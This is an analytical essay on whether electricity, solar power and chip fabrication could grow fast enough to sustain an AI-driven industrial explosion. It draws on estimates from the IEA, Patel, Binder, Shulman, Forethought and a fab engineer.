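A country's power supply can grow faster than America's does today. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that electricity use will grow by 5.5 per cent in China in 2026 and by close to 2 per cent in the United States. But Patel estimates that over 70 per cent of AI data centres are in America, so most of the new demand from AI is falling on a grid that has expanded little in recent years.

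### Forecasts that expect the trend to break

The IEA's forecast is far below 545 gigawatts. According to Tom's Hardware, the agency expects the world's data centres to add another 120 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. Those 90 gigawatts come to about 22 a year, roughly what AI is adding now, so the IEA is in effect predicting that construction will stop accelerating. If chip sales kept to their trend instead, new chips would use up all 90 gigawatts during 2028, leaving no capacity for later ones.

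The IEA's figure is a forecast of what companies will build, given chip shortages and limits on finance as well as electricity, so it doesn't mean that power will run out in 2028. The IEA says that bottlenecks across the supply chain have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but that investment in removing them could allow more growth after 2030. Its forecast for total data-centre demand was right about 2025, when consumption grew by 17 per cent. However, consumption at data centres built for AI grew by 50 per cent that year, and the IEA expects it only to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25 per cent a year. A slowdown that sharp seems unlikely while buyers are still paying more for old chips.

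Ostrovsky is more optimistic about growth, and estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. All US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. He thinks the country can "probably" supply this, because AI companies can pay for new plants and because the grid stopped growing for lack of demand, not for lack of ways to expand. That seems reasonable for 100 gigawatts. But if America kept 70 per cent of the chips in the table, it would need about 380 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which it might not be able to supply.

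### What 200 gigawatts of chips a year would need

Patel's ceiling for 2030 is a yearly flow, so the power it requires builds up over time. His cost estimates give a chip a working life of five years. If factories made 200 gigawatts of chips every year and owners replaced each one after five years, the stock would level off at:

200 gigawatts a year × 5 years = 1,000 gigawatts

Cooling and other losses raise that to about 1,250 gigawatts, a little over a third of the world's average electricity supply in 2030 implied by the IEA's figures. It is also more than the entire US grid could deliver with every plant running, if its capacity is about a terawatt, as Patel says. Even at 106 gigawatts of chips a year, the low end of the range for EUV production, the stock would need about 660 gigawatts.

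The world would not need all this power by 2030, because yearly chip production has to rise to 200 gigawatts first. Patel's estimates of 20 gigawatts in America and a 70 per cent American share imply about 29 gigawatts worldwide in 2026. If yearly production then grew at a constant rate to 200 gigawatts in 2030, chipmakers would produce about 470 gigawatts of chips from 2026 to 2030. Running them would take about 590 gigawatts of power, roughly 410 of it in America.

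Patel's sources of power could just about cover that. The existing grid might provide 200 gigawatts, and new generating equipment would have to provide another 210, which fits his "hundreds of gigawatts". But nearly all of this would have to succeed, including the change in grid rules he says will be difficult. The 200 gigawatts from the grid is also available only once. After 2030 the stock would keep growing towards 1,000 gigawatts, so the world would need roughly another 660 gigawatts within about four years.

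Gas turbines alone could not power such an expansion. If the three large manufacturers sold AI companies all 60 gigawatts of turbines they might make in a year, and operators kept 20 per cent more capacity than they needed, the turbines could run about 40 gigawatts of new servers. The other 160 gigawatts of chips would need another source of power or would go unused.

If the US grid could release Patel's 200 gigawatts tomorrow, chips would be the only limit, because American data centres would need eight years of chip deliveries at the 2026 rate to use all that power.

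### How one developer can grow faster than the total

A limit on the world's compute would not immediately stop a single company whose AI was improving itself, because that company could take compute from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data-centre capacity had roughly tripled in each of the previous two years, from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9.

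Either company can keep this up for a while by outbidding other users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic both chips and power without anyone building a fab or a power station for it.

Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling it, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

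## How fast a power supply can copy itself

Once robots can build power stations, growth depends less on finding workers than on how long the equipment takes to generate the energy used to build it. Today's solar equipment takes about a year, so a solar supply that expanded using only its own output would need at least eight months to double. In 2026, Damon Binder outlined a much lighter solar power system that could double every 9 to 23 days, depending on how far the power must travel and whether batteries store it overnight.

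Nobody has built this system, and AI models did much of the engineering, but even large errors would not change the basic result. If the factories that made it were as heavy as today's and took 18 months each to build, the power supply could still double in a little over three months. This is only the limit on how fast the power supply itself could grow. Chips, robots or building permits could easily make the economy grow more slowly.

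### What today's power sources achieve

Published estimates of energy payback time count the energy needed to mine, refine, manufacture and install the parts. Binder compares these estimates and finds a payback time of around one year for the power sources now in use, including silicon panels in large solar farms.

Two studies of the same panel can still give different times for it to generate the energy used to make it, because many studies count its output as the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. If the power station turned 40 per cent of its fuel's heat into electricity, the panel would seem to generate that energy 2.5 times as fast. An all-electric economy has to make new panels with the electricity itself, so Binder counts only the electricity the panel delivers.

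Binder's figure of 1.57 years for solar power, from US industry data, already assumes that robots do the work and factories run around the clock. It also leaves out equipment that exists only for human workers, such as the offices and driver's cabs discussed in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Even under these assumptions, solar power could not double in less than about 13 months. Making solar power copy itself quickly therefore requires changing the equipment as well as replacing the workers.

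80,000 Hours summarises Shulman's 2024 argument that machines could copy themselves much faster than that. Because some complex living things replicate in days, he considers it conservative to suppose that a machine economy could copy all its parts every few months. This allows for a doubling time of one month, which would require the power supply's payback time to be 43 days or less.

Biology is a weak guide to power supplies, though. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but as Binder points out, they don't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. He thinks even advanced nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and move it across a country. If it could do all its work where it generated the power, the energy needed to copy itself wouldn't alone rule out doubling in a few days.

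### The least energy that materials need

Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. The second law of thermodynamics sets this minimum, so no future technology can get below it. For most materials it is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Other materials are much further above their minimums. For example, refining copper ore can in theory release energy, but miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of metal.

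The energy needed to make each kilogram of bulk material can't be reduced much, so Binder tried to use less material. Energy per kilogram varies only by a factor of ten or so across most materials in a panel, but some layers are thousands of times thicker than others. Much of a panel's weight protects it outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles its power supply every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help make more panels, so Binder designed everything to last one year. If the supply doubled every 16 days, panels more than a year old would make up less than a millionth of the total, and replacing them would take almost no resources.

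### A solar system built to last one year

Binder's panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. A machine unrolls it on the ground and fastens it with steel staples. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre and encloses two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, a square metre would deliver 40 watts on average over the day and night. Making the panel alone takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre, about half of it for the plastic, and the panel would generate that much energy in 28 hours.

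Getting the power to its users takes more energy than making the panels. Copper cables carry the current to the middle of each hectare, where a converter raises the voltage. The power then travels at 500,000 volts along a bare aluminium line on steel towers. Higher voltage allows a thinner line but requires taller towers, and 500,000 volts is close to the cheapest compromise.

Binder chose iron-air batteries for overnight storage. They turn iron ore into iron as they charge, and the iron rusts as they discharge. A battery usually takes several times as much energy to make as it can hold, and using a nearly free material such as ore reduces that energy. Iron-air batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy they take in, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion needs about ten times as much material for the same storage.

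The table gives the energy needed to build each part of the system, in megajoules per watt of average power delivered.

| Distance and storage | Panel | Wiring and lines | Storage | Total | Payback (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 0 km, with storage | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 0.11 | 0.95 | – | 1.06 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 10.4 |
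| 3,000 km, with storage | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 2.45 | 28.4 |

With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, each watt of supply has to run for 10.4 days to produce the 0.90 megajoules used to build it. Storage shortens the payback time at this distance because a line without it must carry the whole day's energy during daylight, which requires about 2.5 times as much metal. Over short distances, the batteries take more energy to make than they save. If making every material took only the theoretical minimum energy, the payback time would fall to 3.4 days, so better chemistry could shorten it about threefold at most.

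### Energy spent before the first power

These payback times don't depend on when the builders spend the energy. At a growth rate g, a delay of d days makes that energy count e^(g × d) times as much, so we need to find the delays next.

Binder estimated how long each production step would take if robots did the work and the factories stood side by side. Most steps would take a few hours. Installing the panels would take a day, partly because a field finished at sunset generates nothing until morning. Refining copper and nickel would take about a week, but the parts made from them account for only about 4 per cent of the energy. The average delay, weighted by energy, is 2.4 days, which lowers the growth ceiling for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage from 35 to 29 per year and lengthens the shortest doubling time from 7.2 to 8.7 days.

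Real supply chains also lose time to shipping, loading and waiting in warehouses. The materials pass through two or three such stages between the mine and the solar field, so a ten-day wait at each would add 20 to 30 days. With 25 extra days, the shortest doubling time would be about 19 days, not counting the factories. Binder expects an automated economy to cut most of these waits to less than a day. That would require most of the supply chain to be in one region, because shipping across an ocean takes weeks.

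### The energy in young factories

A factory that runs for decades spreads the energy used to build it over so much output that each product's share is tiny, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new. At a steady growth rate g, the average age of equipment is 1/g, so at 0.1 per day the average factory has been running for only ten days.

Binder handles this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy used to build the plant. If a production step adds t days to the payback time and its plant has a breakeven time of b days, young factories raise the step's contribution to:

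t × (1 + g × b)

For example, his aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and produces 810 tonnes of metal a year. Making that much aluminium takes about 62 terajoules, so the cell uses as much energy as it took to build in 2.6/62 of a year, or about 16 days. Aluminium accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days of payback time. If the power supply grows at a rate of 0.054 per day, the cell raises aluminium's contribution to 2.97 × (1 + 0.054 × 16), or about 5.5 days.

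Adding up all the steps gives an equation for the fastest possible growth:

g × (T + g × B) = 1

T is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. B is the sum of t × b over every step, which Binder puts at 154 days squared. The growth rate appears twice because faster growth makes the factories younger, which lengthens the payback time and slows growth. Solving for the growth rate gives 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. With factories included, the payback time is 19 days, and the factories account for 8 of them.

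Smelting aluminium, making transmission towers and making the silicon switches inside the converters together contribute 60 per cent of B. The switches contain very little of the system's energy, but the plant that makes them is a kind of chip fab and takes 151 days to break even, almost ten times as long as the smelter.

The last correction is for the time to build the factories. Binder assumes two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for those that run hottest, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly.

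| Design | Payback without factories (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | Doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| 0 km, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |

Distance explains most of the spread in the last column. Storage makes little difference when the factories are next to the panels, because building the factories takes much more energy than building the grid, with or without batteries. At 1,000 kilometres, storage saves a week because it allows a thinner line and lets the factories run at night, so the economy needs fewer of them to make the same amount. Binder calculates that even if materials waited 12 days at every stage of the supply chain, the doubling times would range from about ten days to a month.

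### How far the numbers could be wrong

Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to help design the solar power system, work out the lightest plant for each of 36 production steps, and estimate how long each plant would take to build. The totals in his tables follow from the inputs, but that doesn't show that a smelter as light as the one in his design would survive a year of use.

Binder compared the ten most important plants with their counterparts in US industry today. Seven weighed between one-sixth as much and the same amount, and two were heavier. The lorry fleet weighed one-nineteenth as much, because Binder assumed automated lorries would drive around the clock. When he used the amount of equipment that US industry has today, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, not counting construction delays.

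The construction times are harder to believe. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the fastest construction time for large factories today at about six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days. Most factories take one to two years. The next table shows the results of Binder's equation with longer construction times for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage. The second row is approximate because its value of B is inferred from his 32-day result.

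| Factories | Built in about 3 weeks | Built in 168 days | Built in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As light as Binder assumes | 16 days | 32 days | 67 days |
| As heavy as today's | 36 days | 57 days | 100 days |

The power supply could therefore double every 16 days only if nearly every assumption held, but it could double every few months without better factories. Shulman's figure of "every few months" fits the pessimistic end of the table.

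All these results depend on the lightweight panel, which uses double-layer perovskite cells that the industry has not yet deployed at scale. The laboratory record for efficiency is 28 per cent, and Binder assumes 25 per cent for a finished panel, the top of the range he considers realistic. Sceptics argue that efficient perovskites are unstable and will probably stay that way, but making a panel last one year is much easier than making it last 25.

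Perovskite also matters less at long distances, because the panel accounts for only 17 per cent of the energy in the 1,000-kilometre system. If the panel took five times as much energy to make, the payback time without factories would rise from 10 days to about 18. With ordinary silicon panels, it would be about a year. Binder's result therefore depends on a lightweight film, but not necessarily perovskite. Cadmium telluride, another thin-film material, already works on a large scale, although tellurium is too rare to support nearly as much growth.

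The batteries are a smaller worry. Researchers have tested one of the batteries' catalysts for only hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year. But with simpler catalysts, the batteries would still return about 50 per cent of their energy instead of 55, which would change the doubling time very little.

### Materials and land

The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. Binder compares the materials his system needs with known reserves to find the largest system those reserves could supply. Reserves are deposits that miners can exploit profitably today.

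| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 61 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 69 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | about 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | about 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | about 1,100 TW |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, after the power supply had grown three- or fourfold. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find, but only the perovskite uses it, and Binder thinks the perovskite could be made without it.

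By Binder's own figures, copper reserves would run out at 1,100 terawatts, when solar panels covered less than a fifth of the world's land. All known copper deposits, a larger estimate, would be used up at about 1,700 terawatts, while covering all the land would supply about 6,000. Binder is therefore too optimistic when he writes that copper would start to run short only after panels covered most of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper. A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* quotes Binder's estimate that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, and adds that they are typically lighter.

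These limits would not affect the first few doublings, but fast growth would soon reach them. If the supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow from 18 terawatts to the copper limit in about three months.

Panels supplying 100 terawatts would also cover about 3.4 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of India, assuming 40 watts per square metre and a third more panels to make up for battery losses. When growth stopped, the owners would have to replace the whole system every year. This would use only about 3 per cent of its energy, but it would produce some 340 million tonnes of old film a year, containing several million tonnes of lead. Binder's energy budget includes nothing for collecting or recycling the film.

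### Permission to build and other reasons for a slower pace

Rich countries often restrict the building of homes, factories and power plants. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman acknowledges that these restrictions are costly and have, for example, pushed house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly, and he expects more places to allow rapid construction when the profits are much larger. Binder similarly argues that if one US state banned the robots, the work would move to a neighboring state, and that some country would always allow them.

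Their argument is good reason to expect fast growth somewhere, but not growth close to the physical limit. Most planning authorities take longer than the 16-day doubling time to consider an application, and a country that welcomed one India-sized solar field might still object to a second.

Starting from today's economy would also slow the power supply's growth. Binder estimates that if AI able to do all human work arrived now, and production methods stayed the same, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The factories for a lightweight solar power system don't exist yet, so the first doublings would depend on machines that other industries also wanted.

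Expanding the power supply faster would also speed up the wider economy less than these doubling times suggest. In Binder's calculation for today's technology, making energy free raises the growth ceiling only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of about five and a half months. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. He doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much in a more advanced economy, but he is less sure about robots and silicon chips, which need longer supply chains.

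One reader objected that Binder's earlier solar scenario, in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, had only four hours of battery storage, far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and pointed to his later design, which treats storage more fully. The same reader calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as miners produce today would cost more than the entire economy's output. That could matter for electronics, but Binder's solar power system uses neither metal.

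Vasco Grilo made a broader criticism when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is a fair description of the solar calculation, which estimates how fast a power supply could grow if its owners put everything into growth. Binder argues separately that competition would push them to do so, but that is a claim about politics, and the energy figures aren't evidence for or against it.

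### Fossil fuels and nuclear power

Binder considers wind and hydroelectric power too limited in scale for a much larger economy. He thinks fossil fuel and nuclear plants could in theory take only days or weeks to generate the energy used to build them, as solar could. He sets them aside because fossil fuels will run out and heat the climate, and nuclear plants take too long to build.

With today's technology, a power supply based on fossil fuels can copy itself much faster than one based on solar. Oil and gas extraction has a payback time of 0.11 years, the longest of any industry in Binder's data for the current US economy. That allows a doubling time of about a month, compared with 13 months for solar. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with each source, before allowing for construction delays.

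| Energy source | Growth ceiling (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels, with extraction needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear, at expected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of storage, at expected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Binder claimed that oil would be the first fuel to run short, because building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's reserves. A reader replied that companies already turn coal and gas into oil commercially. Binder agreed that there were plenty of substitutes and said his claim applied only to today's production methods.

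Coal would last longer, but not for long at these growth rates. By Binder's figures, fossil fuel reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, and people now burn about 10 billion tonnes a year. If consumption doubled every year, the reserves would last about six years. Counting all known deposits, which are at least 7.5 times as large, would add only about three more. Binder is therefore right that fossil fuels can't sustain this kind of growth, but they could power the first few doublings. Only concern for the climate would prevent that, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might well burn them anyway, then use the power to build solar factories.

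The case against nuclear power depends on how fast solar power can double. Suppose a reactor took a year to build, with the energy use spread evenly over construction, and then generated that much energy in ten days. Nuclear power could then double no faster than every ten weeks, or every eight months if construction took five years. Both are far too slow to compete with solar power that doubles every 16 days. But if solar factories took 18 months to build and were as heavy as today's, solar power would take about 100 days to double, and reactors that robots could build in a year would be faster.

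## How fast chip production can copy itself

If robots did all the work, chip factories would probably multiply more slowly than Binder's lightweight solar power system, but perhaps about as fast as solar power built by today's methods. Estimates based on the value of equipment suggest that chip production could double in about a year. These estimates leave out most of the time it takes to make the most precise machines and get them working, so the first few doublings would probably take longer.

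Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how chip production could drive its own growth. Robots would mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them. The new chips would train better AI, which would design better robots to build more factories. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence comes from how much equipment today's industries need and how long they take to expand.

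### How input-output tables give a speed limit

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile them, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

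To get a growth rate from the tables, Binder assumes that the economy turns its whole surplus into new equipment, then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. An imaginary economy with two industries, machinery and chips, shows how this works. A plant that makes $1 of machinery a year needs $0.50 of machinery and $0.05 of chips as equipment. A fab that makes $1 of chips a year needs $1.40 of machinery and $0.02 of chips. Nothing wears out. If both industries grow at rate g, their output has to cover all the new equipment:

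machinery made = g × (0.50 × machinery made + 1.40 × chips made)

chips made = g × (0.05 × machinery made + 0.02 × chips made)

Both equations hold when g is 1.62 a year and the economy makes about $8 of chips for every $100 of machinery. The chip industry's own payback time is 0.02 years, or seven days, because a fab contains few chips. If that were the only limit, chips could grow at a rate of 50 a year. The next table shows what happens when fabs become more expensive or slower to build.

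| Machinery needed per $1 of yearly chip output | Chips' own payback | Growth ceiling for the economy (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 2.00 | 4.2 months |
| $1.40 | 7 days | 1.62 | 5.1 months |
| $14 | 7 days | 0.88 | 9.4 months |
| $1.40, two years before the fab opens | 7 days | 0.99 | 8.4 months |

The payback time for chips themselves is seven days in every row of the table, even where fabs cut the economy's growth by more than half. So a short payback time doesn't show that an industry is easy to expand.

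The last row supports Binder's comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that an industry can make up for long lead times by producing more. A two-year wait lowers growth by about 40 per cent but doesn't stop it, because builders can start fabs before anyone needs them. At that growth rate, they would have about six fabs under construction for every one in operation.

### Binder's results for each industry

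Binder applied the method to US data for 2017, assuming the same robot-run factories as in his estimate for ordinary solar power. The solar columns show an economy that gets all its energy from solar electricity.

| Industry | Payback, present energy (days) | Payback, solar (days) | Growth ceiling, present energy (per year) | Growth ceiling, solar (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 | 9.0 | 88.6 |
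| Electric power | 30 | 572 | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 | 17 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Compute | 10 | 10 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | – | – | 1.15 | 0.48 |

With present energy sources, the whole economy has a growth limit of 1.15, while even the slowest industry has a limit of its own nearly eight times as high. The economy's limit therefore comes from the way industries depend on one another, and making energy free raises it only to about 1.5. The solar economy has a lower limit of 0.48. The power supply explains most of it, because its own limit is close to that, at 0.64.

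These results depend on redesigning factories for robots. Without that redesign, the maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year at today's operating hours and 0.79 if factories run around the clock. Allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining lowers the 0.79 to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years.

### What the compute figure leaves out

The ten-day payback time in the compute row is for data centres, not fabs, and counts only the computation needed to build another data centre. Payback in money takes far longer. Binder assumes a $425,000 server rents for about $140,000 a year, so its owner needs about three years of revenue to cover the price. The ten-day figure also leaves out the time it takes to make semiconductors, which account for about half the value of a data centre's equipment.

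Binder's data also blur the difference between fabs and other factories. His tables cover 398 industries, but his figures for equipment cover only about 70 broad groups. In the model, a fab therefore has the same amount of equipment per dollar of sales as the average maker of computers and electronics. Binder acknowledged that he might have missed a chip bottleneck hidden within a larger sector.

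The model treats delays just as coarsely, with one for buildings (typically six months) and one for everything else (typically one month). In the model, a fab therefore goes up as quickly as a warehouse, and an EUV machine arrives as quickly as a forklift.

Measuring inputs by their value can also hide a bottleneck. A data centre would have no advanced chips without EUV machines. But by Patel's figures on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the machines make up only 2.4 per cent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so they would hardly affect a model that ranks inputs by cost.

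Another of Binder's measures does describe chip plants directly. In the 2017 data, a semiconductor factory has to run for 235 days before the electricity used to make its products equals the electricity used to make its equipment. The figure is 38 days for aluminium plants and 732 for trucking companies. If the economy grew at a rate of 1.15 a year, equipping new fabs would add about three-quarters to the energy needed for each chip. That is a substantial increase, but it doesn't suggest that chipmaking needs an extraordinary amount of equipment.

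Binder writes that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not slow growth significantly, but his detailed results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show a larger effect. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times the compute, the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from about 15 months to just over two years.

Much larger errors are possible, because plausible estimates of the compute needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. In Binder's central case, one server replaces 130 workers, so the hardware costs about $3,300 per worker. If AI needed a thousand times as much compute, replacing a worker who costs $70,000 a year would take $3.3 million of hardware. Binder agrees that this could severely limit growth, but expects AI to become more efficient before long.

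Binder is less sure about chips than about mining and smelting, and he finds it harder to work out from basic physics how quickly chip production could copy itself. For chips, his caution deserves more weight than the ten-day payback time.

### TSMC's sales and equipment

Shulman's comparison for 80,000 Hours is cruder but uses a real chipmaker, TSMC. In 2022, TSMC had $100 billion of plant and equipment, equal to about 17 months of its $70 billion annual revenue. If it could spend all its revenue on more equipment at the same prices, it would grow at a continuous rate of 70% a year and double in about a year.

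TSMC also has to buy materials and electricity, so even an automated version of the company could not invest all of its revenue. Replacing its equipment would probably cost more than the equipment's value on the balance sheet, which is normally the original price minus wear. But if AI companies paid twice as much for the same number of wafers, TSMC could afford to replace its equipment in about eight and a half months.

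However, higher prices would not make the equipment quicker to build. The comparison shows that a chipmaker could pay for very fast growth, and that chipmaking isn't unusually capital-intensive, since US manufacturing as a whole owns capital worth about two years of its value added. It leaves out whether ASML and its suppliers could deliver the machines. If they couldn't, the extra money would mostly raise the price of the machines they already make.

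### How fast robots could multiply

Robots would build and maintain the new fabs, so the growth of chip production also depends on how fast the number of robots grows. That number took six years to double most recently. Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the robots, it could at first double in about a year.

One of its two methods compares the value of factories with their output. The other starts from a manual worker's wage of $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

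But that price includes only a small part of the robot factory's cost, because the owner might spread that cost over ten years. If production doubled every year, the factory would have to recover its cost about ten times as fast. Building factories in a few weeks would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would also take over design and management. The same note later gives "a few years" as the likely initial doubling time, so one year is best read as the optimistic end of a loose range.

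Forethought expects growth to speed up because people and AI would learn to make robots with less work. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the robot population can grow twice as fast. Judging by other industries, the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the work per robot halved. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the work per robot halves with every three doublings. The tenth doubling would then begin after a little over four years and take six and a half weeks. If the work per robot halved with every five doublings instead, the tenth would begin after five and a half years and take about three and a half months.

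Eventually, doubling might take only days or weeks. Forethought bases this limit on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week.

Forethought acknowledges that the robots couldn't keep up that pace if some essential machine improved much more slowly and had no substitute. Lithography is an obvious candidate, since its share of the cost of an advanced processor wafer has been rising. Chips have the steepest learning curve on Forethought's list, with costs halving after only a fifth of a doubling in production. But that decline comes mostly from fitting more transistors on each chip, so it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone can build another fab.

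### Whether AI could replace the specialists

Shulman's interviewer objected that fabs take years to build and that construction might stay slow even with plenty of robots. Shulman blamed the slow pace on fear of weak demand and a shortage of skilled people, and pointed out that makers of other complex products have grown by 30 or 50 per cent a year for many years. At those rates, production doubles every 2.6 or 1.7 years.

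Shulman thought that chipmakers were underestimating AI. In 2023, TSMC said that AI chips brought in 6 per cent of its revenue and expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Chiam and colleagues estimate that by 2026, AI was taking nearly 60 per cent of the wafers on TSMC's 3 nm process. Revenue and wafers are different measures, but the scale of the change supports Shulman's view. A chipmaker that no longer doubted demand could order machines and start construction much earlier.

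AI could also supply the missing expertise, at first by guiding human workers. Shulman expects such AI systems to find improvements throughout the supply chain and to keep slower suppliers running day and night. They would also choose designs that factories could make quickly, even if those designs were less efficient over ten years.

Binder points out that people from every other job could move to the work that AI can't do. If only one task in 20 still needed a human, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This works better for ordinary construction than for EUV mirrors, because a million former office workers wouldn't know how to do the work of Zeiss's specialists. AI would have to learn that skill from the specialists or work it out by experiment.

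### Why fabs might stay slow

An engineer who develops AI for one of Samsung's American fabs argues the opposite in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The engineer guesses that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, the growth of advanced chip capacity would rise from 14 per cent a year to only 17 or 18 per cent over the next two or three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five.

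The engineer agrees with Shulman that AI could remove the shortage of engineers, and thinks it could train new technicians quickly, since basic courses take only eight to ten weeks. The two disagree about what would still be slow once there were enough skilled workers. According to the engineer, assembling an EUV machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months.

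Reaching a high yield (the share of chips that work) takes even longer. A small change in step 50 can cause a defect in step 350, and some faults appear only when the fab processes a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to make real wafers, study the failures, adjust the process and try again. One batch can take months, and learning to make a new generation of chips has usually taken one to two years. If each batch took three months, engineers would get four to eight attempts in that time. An AI that learned twice as much from each batch could need half as many and save six months to a year, but each batch would still take three months.

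The engineer thinks robots would not help much inside the fab, because specialised machines already do nearly everything except maintenance. A general-purpose robot that confused two similar seals could ruin a lot of production, so chipmakers would test it for months before trusting it.

This first-hand account of the delays is more convincing than the growth figures, which the engineer calls a guess. The baseline looks low, because ASML's planned output for 2026 would increase the stock of EUV machines by more than a fifth without any help from advanced AI. The guess also covers too short a period for most new factories to open, so it is of little use for predicting the 2030s. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML reach 200 machines a year within two years.

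### How much a long chain slows growth

A slow process delays the first new chips, but it doesn't limit how many fabs can go through it at once. For example, concrete can harden at a hundred sites in the same month. By the engineer's figures, it takes roughly two to four years to order, receive and install an EUV machine and get a good yield. Even if each round of expansion had to finish before the next began, the doubling time would depend on how much larger each round was than the last.

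| Each round compared with the last | Two-year rounds | Four-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 times as large | 7 months | 14 months |
| 100 times as large | 3.6 months | 7 months |

To reach the middle row with four-year rounds, ASML would have to increase its output from 65 machines a year to 650 in four years. Its planned growth of 30 per cent a year would take it to about 186. The machines cost so little compared with the data centres they supply that money would not be the main obstacle. Reaching 650 would depend largely on whether Zeiss, Cymer and their own suppliers could also expand tenfold in that time. Input-output data are too coarse to show how much specialised equipment their expansion would take.

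Repetition would also shorten some of the delay. Much of the time spent improving yields goes into developing a new manufacturing process, and an economy that wanted more of the same chips could copy a process that already worked. Binder estimates that robot crews could put up the buildings in three to six months. Tenfold growth in four years therefore seems possible after AI has mastered the specialists' work, but unlikely in the first few years, when the slowest suppliers would still be building their own factories.

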